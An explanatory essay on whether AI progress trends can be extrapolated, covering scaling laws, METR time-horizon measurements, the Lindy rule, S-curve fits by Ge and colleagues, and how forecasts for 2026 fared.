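# Can the trend of AI progress be extrapolated indefinitely?

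## Scaling laws, time trends and the shapes growth can take

Trend extrapolation, or forecasting by continuing a curve fitted to past data, has become one of the main ways of forecasting AI progress. Forecasters plot some measure of what AI models can do against each model's release date. On several of these charts, the points have stayed close to a rising line for years, and forecasters extend the line to estimate what models will do two or five years from now.

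The simplest argument for extrapolation is that the line has risen for years, so it will go on rising. In the blog post *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, who works on the best known of these charts, describes this as an intuition that AI progress is "remarkably regular over time", and adds that debate rarely persuades people of it. Instead, they make their own guesses about the future and then notice that the straight line did better.

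The inference leaves open how long the trend will hold. Someone who makes it may mean only another year or two, while a bolder forecaster means until AI reaches some level that matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), for instance, extends the trend to the point where a model could do software tasks that take a person a month. Some people talk as if the trend will never end.

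These claims need very different amounts of support. Five or six years of steady growth is decent evidence about next year. It is weaker evidence about a level eight doublings away, because the inputs that drive growth could become scarcer or more plentiful before then. Past data could never be enough to show that growth will continue forever, because any finite set of points fits infinitely many curves that agree up to today and diverge afterwards.

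### Scaling laws and time trends

Arguments about extrapolating AI progress use two kinds of fitted line, which people often confuse. A scaling law relates a model's error to the compute used to train it (the number of arithmetic operations), the amount of training data, or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). A time trend relates a measure of progress to the date.

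The classic scaling laws for language models come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained a large collection of models on web text, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, and recorded each one's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. Plotted against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the losses fell along a straight line. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A straight line on two logarithmic axes is a power law, which in its general form reads

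L = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because people can finish a sentence in more than one way and even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible error. Kaplan and colleagues had no L₀ in their formula. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later researchers added it because it improved the fit, and they interpret it as the randomness of natural text.

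For compute, Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05. Others have since refined their work, but the old estimate still illustrates the arithmetic. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.891, which is a cut of about 11%. (In the original formula, without L₀, the 11% comes off the whole loss.) The next factor of ten takes 11% off what is left. Starting from 100 units of reducible error, three such steps lead to 89.1, then 79.4, then 70.8. The gains shrink from 10.9 to 9.7 to 8.6 units, while each step requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the reducible error would require 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

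That is a law of sharply diminishing returns, and it may seem odd that anyone cites it as grounds for expecting steady progress. The steadiness comes from the spending. Suppose compute grows by a constant factor each year, so that C = C₁·e^(gt), with t in years and g the growth rate. Put this into the power law and the reducible error becomes

a·C₁^(−b)·e^(−bgt)

which falls by the same percentage every year. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time of training compute at six to ten months. At the fast end compute quadruples each year, and with b = 0.05 the reducible error then drops by 6.7% a year, for as long as the quadrupling lasts.

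Suppose instead that a developer starts with one unit of compute and adds one unit every year. The first 11% cut takes nine years, the second another ninety, and the third another nine hundred. The scaling law is the same in both cases, but progress over time is steady only while compute grows exponentially. How long that growth can last depends on chips, electricity and money.

The formula for a time trend has no place for any of this. In its usual version it is

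log y = β₀ + β₁·d

where y is the measure of progress, d is the release date and β₁ is the slope. The date causes nothing. Between 2019 and 2025 developers bought more chips, gathered more data, found methods that gave the same performance from less compute, and added new stages of training. β₁ lumps all of that together. Kwa and colleagues note that the compute behind the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and early 2025. Anyone who extends a time trend drawn over those years is assuming, usually without saying so, that the whole bundle of inputs will go on growing at a similar pace, or that one of them will speed up when another slows.

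A scaling law could hold perfectly even if the time trend stalled because developers stopped adding compute. A time trend could also continue through a slowdown in compute if better methods made up the difference. Evidence that one is reliable therefore does not show that the other is, although people often use it that way.

Scaling laws are fits to past data, just as time trends are, although they look more like physics and can seem more trustworthy for that reason. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes why loss follows a power law as a fundamental question whose answer "remains unclear". Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the power law at the top of the range they tested, but still wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually", since loss cannot fall below zero.

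### Four shapes of growth

Whether a rising trend continues depends on the curve it follows, and four curves cover most of the debate. In the formulas below, t is time. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

| Growth | Formula | On ordinary axes | On a logarithmic vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = y₀ + k·t | A straight line | Rises quickly, then ever more gently |
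| Exponential | y = y₀·2^(t/T) | Curves upward, ever steeper | A straight line |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | An S: steepens, then levels off at K | Nearly straight at first, then bends over to the horizontal |
| Hyperbolic | y = A / (D − t) | Shoots up towards a vertical wall at date D | Still curves upward, towards the same wall |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, with doubling time T. Most of the straight lines in AI forecasting are exponentials plotted on a logarithmic axis. They can mislead a reader who looks only at the picture, because the line looks steady while the quantity grows by a larger amount each year.

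Hyperbolic growth is the simplest case of superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Its doubling time is always half the time remaining until the date D, when the formula gives infinity. With eight years to go, the quantity doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. Nobody expects growth to follow the formula all the way to D. People who use it mean that growth will feed on itself until something outside the formula intervenes.

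The logistic curve causes the most trouble for forecasters because its early growth is nearly exponential. Its proportional growth rate is r·(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate of the exponential it initially resembles. The rate is 1% below r when y is at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below r when y is at 10%. It falls to half of r at the inflection point t₀, where y reaches half of K and the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten.

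Suppose the length of the tasks a model can do is now one hour and will follow a logistic curve that levels off at one working month, or 167 hours. At 0.6% of its ceiling, it is growing only 0.6% more slowly than an exponential would, and no real data set is clean enough to show that difference. Kwa and colleagues note of their own chart that the early part of any logistic curve looks very much like an exponential, and that while there is no sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether a plateau will come.

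Because all S-curves begin like exponentials, a clean exponential record does not rule out a ceiling, but it also does not show where a ceiling is or that one is near. The bend in an S-curve appears somewhat earlier on a logarithmic axis than on an ordinary one, because the slope on a logarithmic axis starts to fall before the inflection point. But by the time a forecaster can be confident about the bend, much of the time when a warning would have been useful has passed.

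### Three measures of progress

The shape also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Most AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are poorly suited to long-run charts. Scores run from 0 to 100%, so every benchmark produces something like an S-curve regardless of the underlying progress, and last decade's models score zero on a benchmark hard enough for this year's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* began as an attempt to find a single vertical axis that would last for many years, co-author David Rein said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*.

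He and his colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, chose the time horizon as their axis. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They assembled 170 tasks, of which 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, cybersecurity, machine-learning and reasoning problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Another seven were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. The remaining 66 were short, single-step tasks, written so that the team could also measure models from before 2023. At the short end, a person needs three seconds to say which of several files is a shell script. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and one of the longest tasks, rewriting a financial backtesting tool to run about 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

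People with relevant expertise then attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. The models attempted the same tasks.

For each model, the team then fitted a curve to its successes and failures. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the formula as

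p = σ(β·(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is here the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success fades as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the horizon. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is exactly one half. This is a logistic curve again, but it describes one model across tasks of different lengths, and it implies nothing about whether progress over the years follows a logistic.

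Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter, or about ten minutes for this model. Since the curve is symmetric in log t, its chance of success on a task five times longer than the 50% horizon, or about four hours, would be about 20%. The raw results broadly fit this pattern. In the blog version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take them more than about four hours. A horizon always refers to the time people need for a task, and the model may finish much sooner.

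Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date for 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. The choice of a 50% success rate hardly affects the slope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives METR's doubling times as 212 days at 50% success and 213 at 80%.

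Ge and colleagues cite an R² of 0.98 for METR's fit, meaning that the fitted line accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. Kwa and colleagues, who made the fit, give a figure of at least 0.96, depending on the exact data and method. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the same points badly, but the high R² can't rule out a logistic curve, whose early stretch would have practically the same R². The fit is therefore good evidence only that growth was close to exponential over those six years.

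Extending the line forward gave a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. This forecast is much more sensitive to errors in the line's slope than to errors in its level. METR estimates that if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, or just over three doublings, the date would move by only about two years. Kwa and colleagues compare the two kinds of error using OpenAI's o1 model, whose horizon was 39 minutes. A month is eight doublings longer, which would take 4.8 years at the historical pace. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the month would arrive 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would arrive 4.8 years later. The published range accounts for noise in the measurements but not for a future change in the trend, which the researchers count among the main sources of their uncertainty.

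METR revised the estimate in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using a suite expanded to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, still about seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and shorter still for those released since 2024. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise, so any single doubling time should be read as specific to the tasks used to measure it. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

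The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines ordinary benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability, to try to get around the ceilings of the individual benchmarks. It is published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design in which a candidate's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. It treats models as the candidates and whole benchmarks as the questions, then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, but there is enough overlap to put them all on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 scores 144.6, GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150,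 and GPT-5.4 Pro of March 2026 scores 158.6.

The unit of the ECI is a convention, as it is for IQ, so it makes no sense to call a model at 150 some percentage better than one at 140. In this kind of statistical model, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success on a question by the same factor. One step might raise a candidate's chance from 50% to 73%, and another step of the same size from 73% to 88%. The time horizon formula has the same structure, with log h in place of ability, so linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

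Scaling laws describe pretraining loss, the most basic of the measures. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The resulting model is called a base model. At each point in a text, the base model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. If that probability were always one in ten, the loss would be the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely options, so people also call the loss log-perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction, so progress on this measure appears as a falling line.

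In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, and that we should therefore track how fast prediction improves. A fair comparison requires test text that is the same for every model and kept out of the training data. OpenAI used a fixed set drawn from its own code and published results for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted these results against release dates. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, equivalent to a drop in perplexity of roughly 2% a year, until early 2026, when the decline became about seven times steeper. Scaling laws predict loss, but this chart shows a time trend, so its slope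 combines the effects of extra compute and better methods.

The measures also differ in how their trends could end. Loss has a floor at L₀, so its line must eventually flatten even if models keep becoming more useful. The time horizon has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, and that the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially to become infinite at a finite date. The same series of models could therefore show loss levelling off while the time horizon rises ever faster.

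## The case for expecting the trend to continue

Most people who expect AI progress to continue on trend accept that it will eventually slow, but they disagree with sceptics about when. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concedes that no process can grow forever and that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve. But he argues that this shouldn't reassure anyone, because the ceiling may be far above the level that worries people, and forecasters who say a trend is about to flatten have often been too early.

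Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who earlier worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero, had argued along the same lines in September 2025, in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. The "again" refers to Covid-19. In early 2020 anyone could extend the curve of infections a few weeks ahead, yet most politicians and journalists still treated a pandemic as a remote possibility. Schrittwieser thought people were repeating the mistake with AI. They saw models make programming errors and concluded that models would never program well, although a few years earlier models could not do the same work at all. The comparison suits a short forecast better than a long one, because an epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect, which makes it Alexander's textbook example of a sigmoid.

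joelbkr extends the claim from one chart to many. His working assumption is that AI abilities stand at very different levels in different fields but climb at similar rates, so that writing quality and research taste would also double every three to seven months. He doesn't believe this literally and offers it as a starting point. There is some support for it: METR found similar exponential trends when it measured time horizons outside software, though at different levels.

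The evidence is weaker for work that no program can grade. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is an improvement, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

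### Ceilings announced too early

Alexander's evidence is a list of forecasts in which growth levelled off too soon. One comes from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body whose yearly *World Energy Outlook* includes projections for solar power. For years these showed annual installations levelling off almost immediately, but installations kept growing. The 2009 edition projected that total capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, 14 years early. The agency says its projections are scenarios showing what would follow from a given set of policies, not forecasts. That is a fair defence of one low projection, but a weaker defence of projections that were too low year after year.

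Solar's growth rate fell over time, although Alexander writes that it was the same every year. Capacity grew by roughly 44% a year from 23 gigawatts to about 300 at the end of 2016, then by a little under 30% a year to more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency was right that growth would slow, but it badly underestimated the amount of solar power because growth of nearly 30% a year is far from levelling off.

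Alexander's example from demography is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. Each new projection showed the decline slowing, but the rates kept falling at a steady pace. In South Korea, an extreme case, the UN's 2022 projections put fertility in 2023 at about 0.9 children per woman, but the recorded figure was 0.72. The rate then rose to 0.75 in 2024, the first increase in nine years. Alexander acknowledges that South Korea's trend may have reversed, while fertility in Chile and Colombia is still falling. The first example on his list is the S-curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. The next model released exceeded those curves.

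Experts have been making the same mistake about life expectancy for much longer. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) plots the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year since 1840. It rose in a nearly straight line, by almost three months per year, from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Throughout the twentieth century, experts published limits to life expectancy, and some country exceeded them on average five years after publication. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a limit of 64.75 years. He did not have data for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Maori women had already passed that limit in 1921.

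The line has not held up as well since 2002. Japanese women's life expectancy rose by about two and a half years between 2000 and 2024, whereas Oeppen and Vaupel's slope would have given them nearly six. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) examines people grouped by birth year in 23 rich countries. For those born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the paper forecasts gains 37 to 52% smaller. Most of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in death rates at young ages. Falling child mortality drove much of the earlier progress, and once very few children die, reducing it further adds little to life expectancy.

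The people who predicted ceilings were wrong for most of a century before the trend slowed. Their record is a good reason to distrust the next confident prediction of a ceiling, particularly one based on little more than a feeling that things have gone far enough. But it is a poor guide to how often trends end, because Alexander calls his list a "Hall of Fame" of misidentified sigmoids, so he chose cases in which the early predictions had failed. He does mention airspeed records, which levelled off, but a fair count would have to pick its trends before anyone knew how they turned out.

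### The Lindy rule

If most predictions that a trend will end come too early, a forecaster still needs to estimate how long it will last. Alexander thinks the best way to do this is to understand the process behind the trend. For people who don't, he recommends what he calls Lindy's Law, the default assumption that a process will continue for about as long as it already has.

The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment of its life. Call its age so far A, its total lifetime L, and the fraction of its life already over f = A/L. If the moment is random, f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next T years if L is less than A + T, which is the same as f being greater than A/(A + T). The chance of that is

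1 − A/(A + T) = T/(A + T)

Alexander counts from 2019, the usual start of the era of scaling up language models, so A is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, as he says. The chance that it ends within seven years is 7/14, or one half. Seven years is therefore the median time remaining, although he says the trend should continue that long "on average". The average is infinite because the formula assigns so much probability to extremely long lifetimes.

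He illustrates the formula with two geysers, each with a sign showing when it last erupted. If the first erupted ten minutes ago, the chance that it will erupt again within the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If the second erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. The time since the last eruption is therefore informative even to a visitor who knows nothing else about geysers.

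The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same reasoning in *Nature* in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and worked out even odds that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. A 90% interval assumes that between 5% and 95% of the total lifetime has passed, so the time remaining is between 1/19 of the time elapsed and 19 times the time elapsed. For a seven-year-old trend, that is between about four months and 133 years. Such a wide interval reflects how little we know, but it is not much help for planning.

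The 22% also depends heavily on the date from which A is counted. Alexander describes A as the time since the trend last changed shape, and it plausibly changed in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became about twice as fast in early 2024. If we count from 2024, A is 2, and the chance of another change within two years is 2/4, or 50%. If we count from early 2026, when the decline in OpenAI's pretraining loss steepened, A is less than one and the chance is above two thirds.

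joelbkr doubts that the change in 2024 was as real as it looks. With about 20 effective data points, he thinks, luck is hard to rule out. He also suspects that the longer tasks in METR's suite favour AI, some because the model can check its score as often as it likes. And developers increasingly train models on the kind of task that is easy to grade, which is also the kind that METR can use, so the measured progress could be genuine while describing a narrower and narrower slice of work. Someone who accepts all this can keep A at 7. But it is an awkward defence of extrapolation, because it saves the long trend by casting doubt on what the chart has been measuring lately.

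Dating the trend from 2024 instead of 2019 weakens the forecast less than the jump from 22% to 50% suggests, because progress has been faster since 2024. If the trend began in 2024, the median outcome is two more years of tenfold annual growth, which would multiply the time horizon by 100. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to 1,200 hours, or about seven working months. If the trend began in 2019, the median outcome is seven more years of doubling every seven months, which is 12 doublings, or about a 4,000-fold increase. Both outcomes exceed the one-month horizon in METR's original forecast.

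Under this rule, the trend "ends" whenever it changes shape, including when it speeds up, as it did in 2024. The 22% therefore covers acceleration as well as slowdown, and only part of it supports the view that AI progress will flatten.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People notice a trend once it has become striking, and an exponential is most striking late in its life. If forecasters only look at trends past their halfway point, f lies between 0.5 and 1. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years then doubles to 44%, and the trend cannot last more than another seven years. This may be too pessimistic for AI, because some forecasters started early. Kaplan and colleagues were fitting curves in 2020, one year into Alexander's era. But far more people extrapolate the trend now, and they became interested because it had already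 risen so far.

Life expectancy shows that the rule can fail even when a trend has a long record. In 2002 Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line was about 160 years old, so the rule gave an 11% chance of a change within the next 20 years. The slowdown came within that time. Something with an 11% chance will sometimes happen, but a demographer could have done better than the rule by asking where the gains were coming from, since deaths in childhood can only fall so far.

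That kind of knowledge should replace the rule. The rule gives a 90-year-old woman even odds of living to 180, which nobody believes because we know how long people live. It effectively treats every timescale as equally likely in advance, so a lifetime of one to ten years is as probable as one of ten to a hundred. AI forecasters know more than that, including what data centres cost and roughly how fast companies can build them. Alexander agrees, and reports that people who study these things expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years, then possibly speed up if AI begins to improve itself.

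He uses the Lindy rule mostly to place a burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level. If they have a model of the process, he wants to know whether it includes obvious factors, such as data centre growth and the pace of algorithmic progress, and where it differs from existing models. If they don't have one, he wants to know why they aren't using the Lindy rule. Claims of a ceiling based only on intuition rightly do badly against this challenge.

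But optimists who extend the trend for decades need a model just as much as sceptics do. With A at 7, the chance that the trend lasts more than another 20 years is 7/27, or 26%, and this chance falls towards zero as T increases. The rule therefore gives no support to the idea that the trend will never end.

### Schrittwieser's predictions for 2026

Unlike most people in this debate, Schrittwieser gave dates for his forecasts. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reported his predictions that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

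The eight-hour figure is close to what extrapolating the trend alone would give. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so reaching eight hours takes 1.8 more doublings. That would happen by about September 2026 if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and by about March 2026 if it doubles every four.

On METR's chart, the prediction came true early. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone doesn't prove that the model had passed eight hours, but the raw results support that conclusion. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

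The levels on this chart are much less certain than the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. Fixing it cut some of them by 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the date of an eight-hour horizon by only a little over one doubling time.

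In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the horizon for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she allowed for a recent speed-up and put her median at 24 hours and her 80th percentile at 40. By early March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. joelbkr describes a similar experience of giving up caution because of the data, although in this case the long-run trend also looked too cautious. One noisy measurement is weak evidence for such a large revision. At one doubling every seven months, the five-hour horizon of Opus 4.5 would have grown to about 6.4 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is within the measurement's confidence interval.

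METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job. It compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. OpenAI's internal figures support this. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that the company's agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks staff gave them. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. If 46% is typical, the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could complete half the time was still nearer three hours than eight, months after Schrittwieser's deadline. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI observed internally for matched models, and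 41 times Google's.

But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon on easily checked software projects was between a month and several years, though the horizon at high reliability was much shorter. So the prediction was right, and even conservative, for work with a clear specification and an automatic test, but too optimistic for much of the work that people in an AI company give to AI.

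His forecast about experts was based on GDPval, an OpenAI test built from real work products in 44 occupations, with 30 tasks for each. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The forecast came true on that test a year early, in December 2025, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the human experts in 70.9% of comparisons.

A stricter test gave a less favourable result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. None met it, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch is a single research group, and its work can't settle a claim about many industries. But with less than a month of 2026 left, whether Schrittwieser was right about experts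 depends on whether matching them means producing a document that a judge likes as much or doing the job to an employer's standard.

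## The case for expecting growth to flatten

People who expect AI progress to flatten start from the premise that nothing grows forever, which Alexander grants. AI progress uses up chips, electricity, money, training text and researchers' working hours, all of which are finite. Exponential growth is therefore always the early part of a curve that eventually stops being exponential.

Even a limit far above today's level of computing power could be reached soon, because exponential growth covers the distance quickly. Suppose the largest training run now uses 1% of the computing power that the world could devote to a single run, and that compute per run quadruples every year. The largest run would then need all of it in 3.3 years. If the world's capacity were ten times larger, the largest run would reach the limit only 1.7 years later. If capacity instead doubled every year from the original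 level, the largest run would still reach the limit in under seven years.

Sceptics conclude that the burden of proof lies on whoever says the ceiling is distant. Alexander puts it on whoever says the ceiling is near, and offers the Lindy rule as the default. Who is right depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Anyone who predicts that a steady trend will stop within one more doubling should give a reason. But training compute and time horizons have doubled at similar speeds since 2019, so if that pattern holds, ten more doublings of the horizon would take roughly a thousand times today's compute. Anyone who predicts those ten doublings should be able to say where the compute will come from, or what will replace it.

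The premise that inputs are finite is not enough to calculate the ceiling. It was just as true in 2019, when it would have been a bad reason to expect a plateau by 2021. Ability can also keep growing after an input reaches its limit, because better methods get more out of the same compute. How much of each input remains is a separate, empirical question.

Some of the flattening that people point to comes from measuring progress on a scale that stops at 100%. The March 2026 blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four charts that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had offered as evidence of exponential improvement. All four plot percentages. On GDPval, the test of professional work products, the exponential curve on Mollick's chart doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March. It would have passed 100% around 21 April, which is impossible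 because the chart shows how often AI beats human experts. The post is right that an S-curve fits such scores better, but that is true of any benchmark capped at 100%, so it isn't evidence that the models themselves are near a limit.

The same post makes a better argument, that scores may be improving partly because developers let models run for longer. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 on its highest setting came first at a cost of $8.08 per attempt, and GPT-5.2 came second at $5.07. GPT-5.1 on a medium setting cost $0.28 and scored much lower. Progress of this kind continues only if someone keeps increasing the budget. Higher spending can't fully explain the scores, though, because the older o1 model cost $0.83 per attempt, about three times as much as GPT-5.1, and was among the lowest scorers.

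### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's two models

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, all at the University of Pennsylvania, made the most specific case for flattening in February 2026. Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to their time horizons:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. They chose the three constants γ, δ₁ and δ₂ to minimise the average squared gap between the curve and the 15 horizons. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future, which they took as a reason not to expect a plateau soon.

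Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, and say their goal is "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth".

A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so the inflection date can be used to make a rough estimate of the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's horizons for OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 as 92 and 110 minutes. Those models came out in April and July 2025, on either side of the inflection point. The horizon at the inflection point was therefore about 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

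Their second model treats a language model's ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

The first factor, b, is the ability of the base model. The second, r, is the contribution of reasoning, meaning training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It applies only to models with that training, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes a strong base model much more useful. When both factors are S-curves, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models had begun to plateau because further scaling cost too much, and reasoning arrived in time to keep the overall trend rising.

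They also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces) in place of the two S-curves. The errors below are in squared minutes, and the last column gives their square roots, which show the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
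| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Much of the single S-curve's large apparent advantage comes from measuring the errors in minutes. GPT-4 has a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 has one of 137 minutes. A curve that gives GPT-4 eight minutes is wrong by a factor of two and adds 16 to the total of squared errors. A curve that is only 10% off for GPT-5 misses by 13.7 minutes and adds 188, almost 12 times as much.

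METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so errors are measured as ratios. On that scale, missing GPT-4 by a factor of two adds 0.48 to the squared error and missing GPT-5 by 10% adds 0.009, so the GPT-4 error matters about 50 times as much. When errors are squared in minutes instead, models with horizons of a few seconds or minutes have almost no influence on the fit. The S-curve is in effect a fit of three constants to the eight models from o1-preview onwards, whose horizons rose in nearly a straight line on ordinary axes. Testing whether growth has been exponential since 2019 requires the logarithm, because a constant growth rate means that the horizon grows by the same ratio in each equal period.

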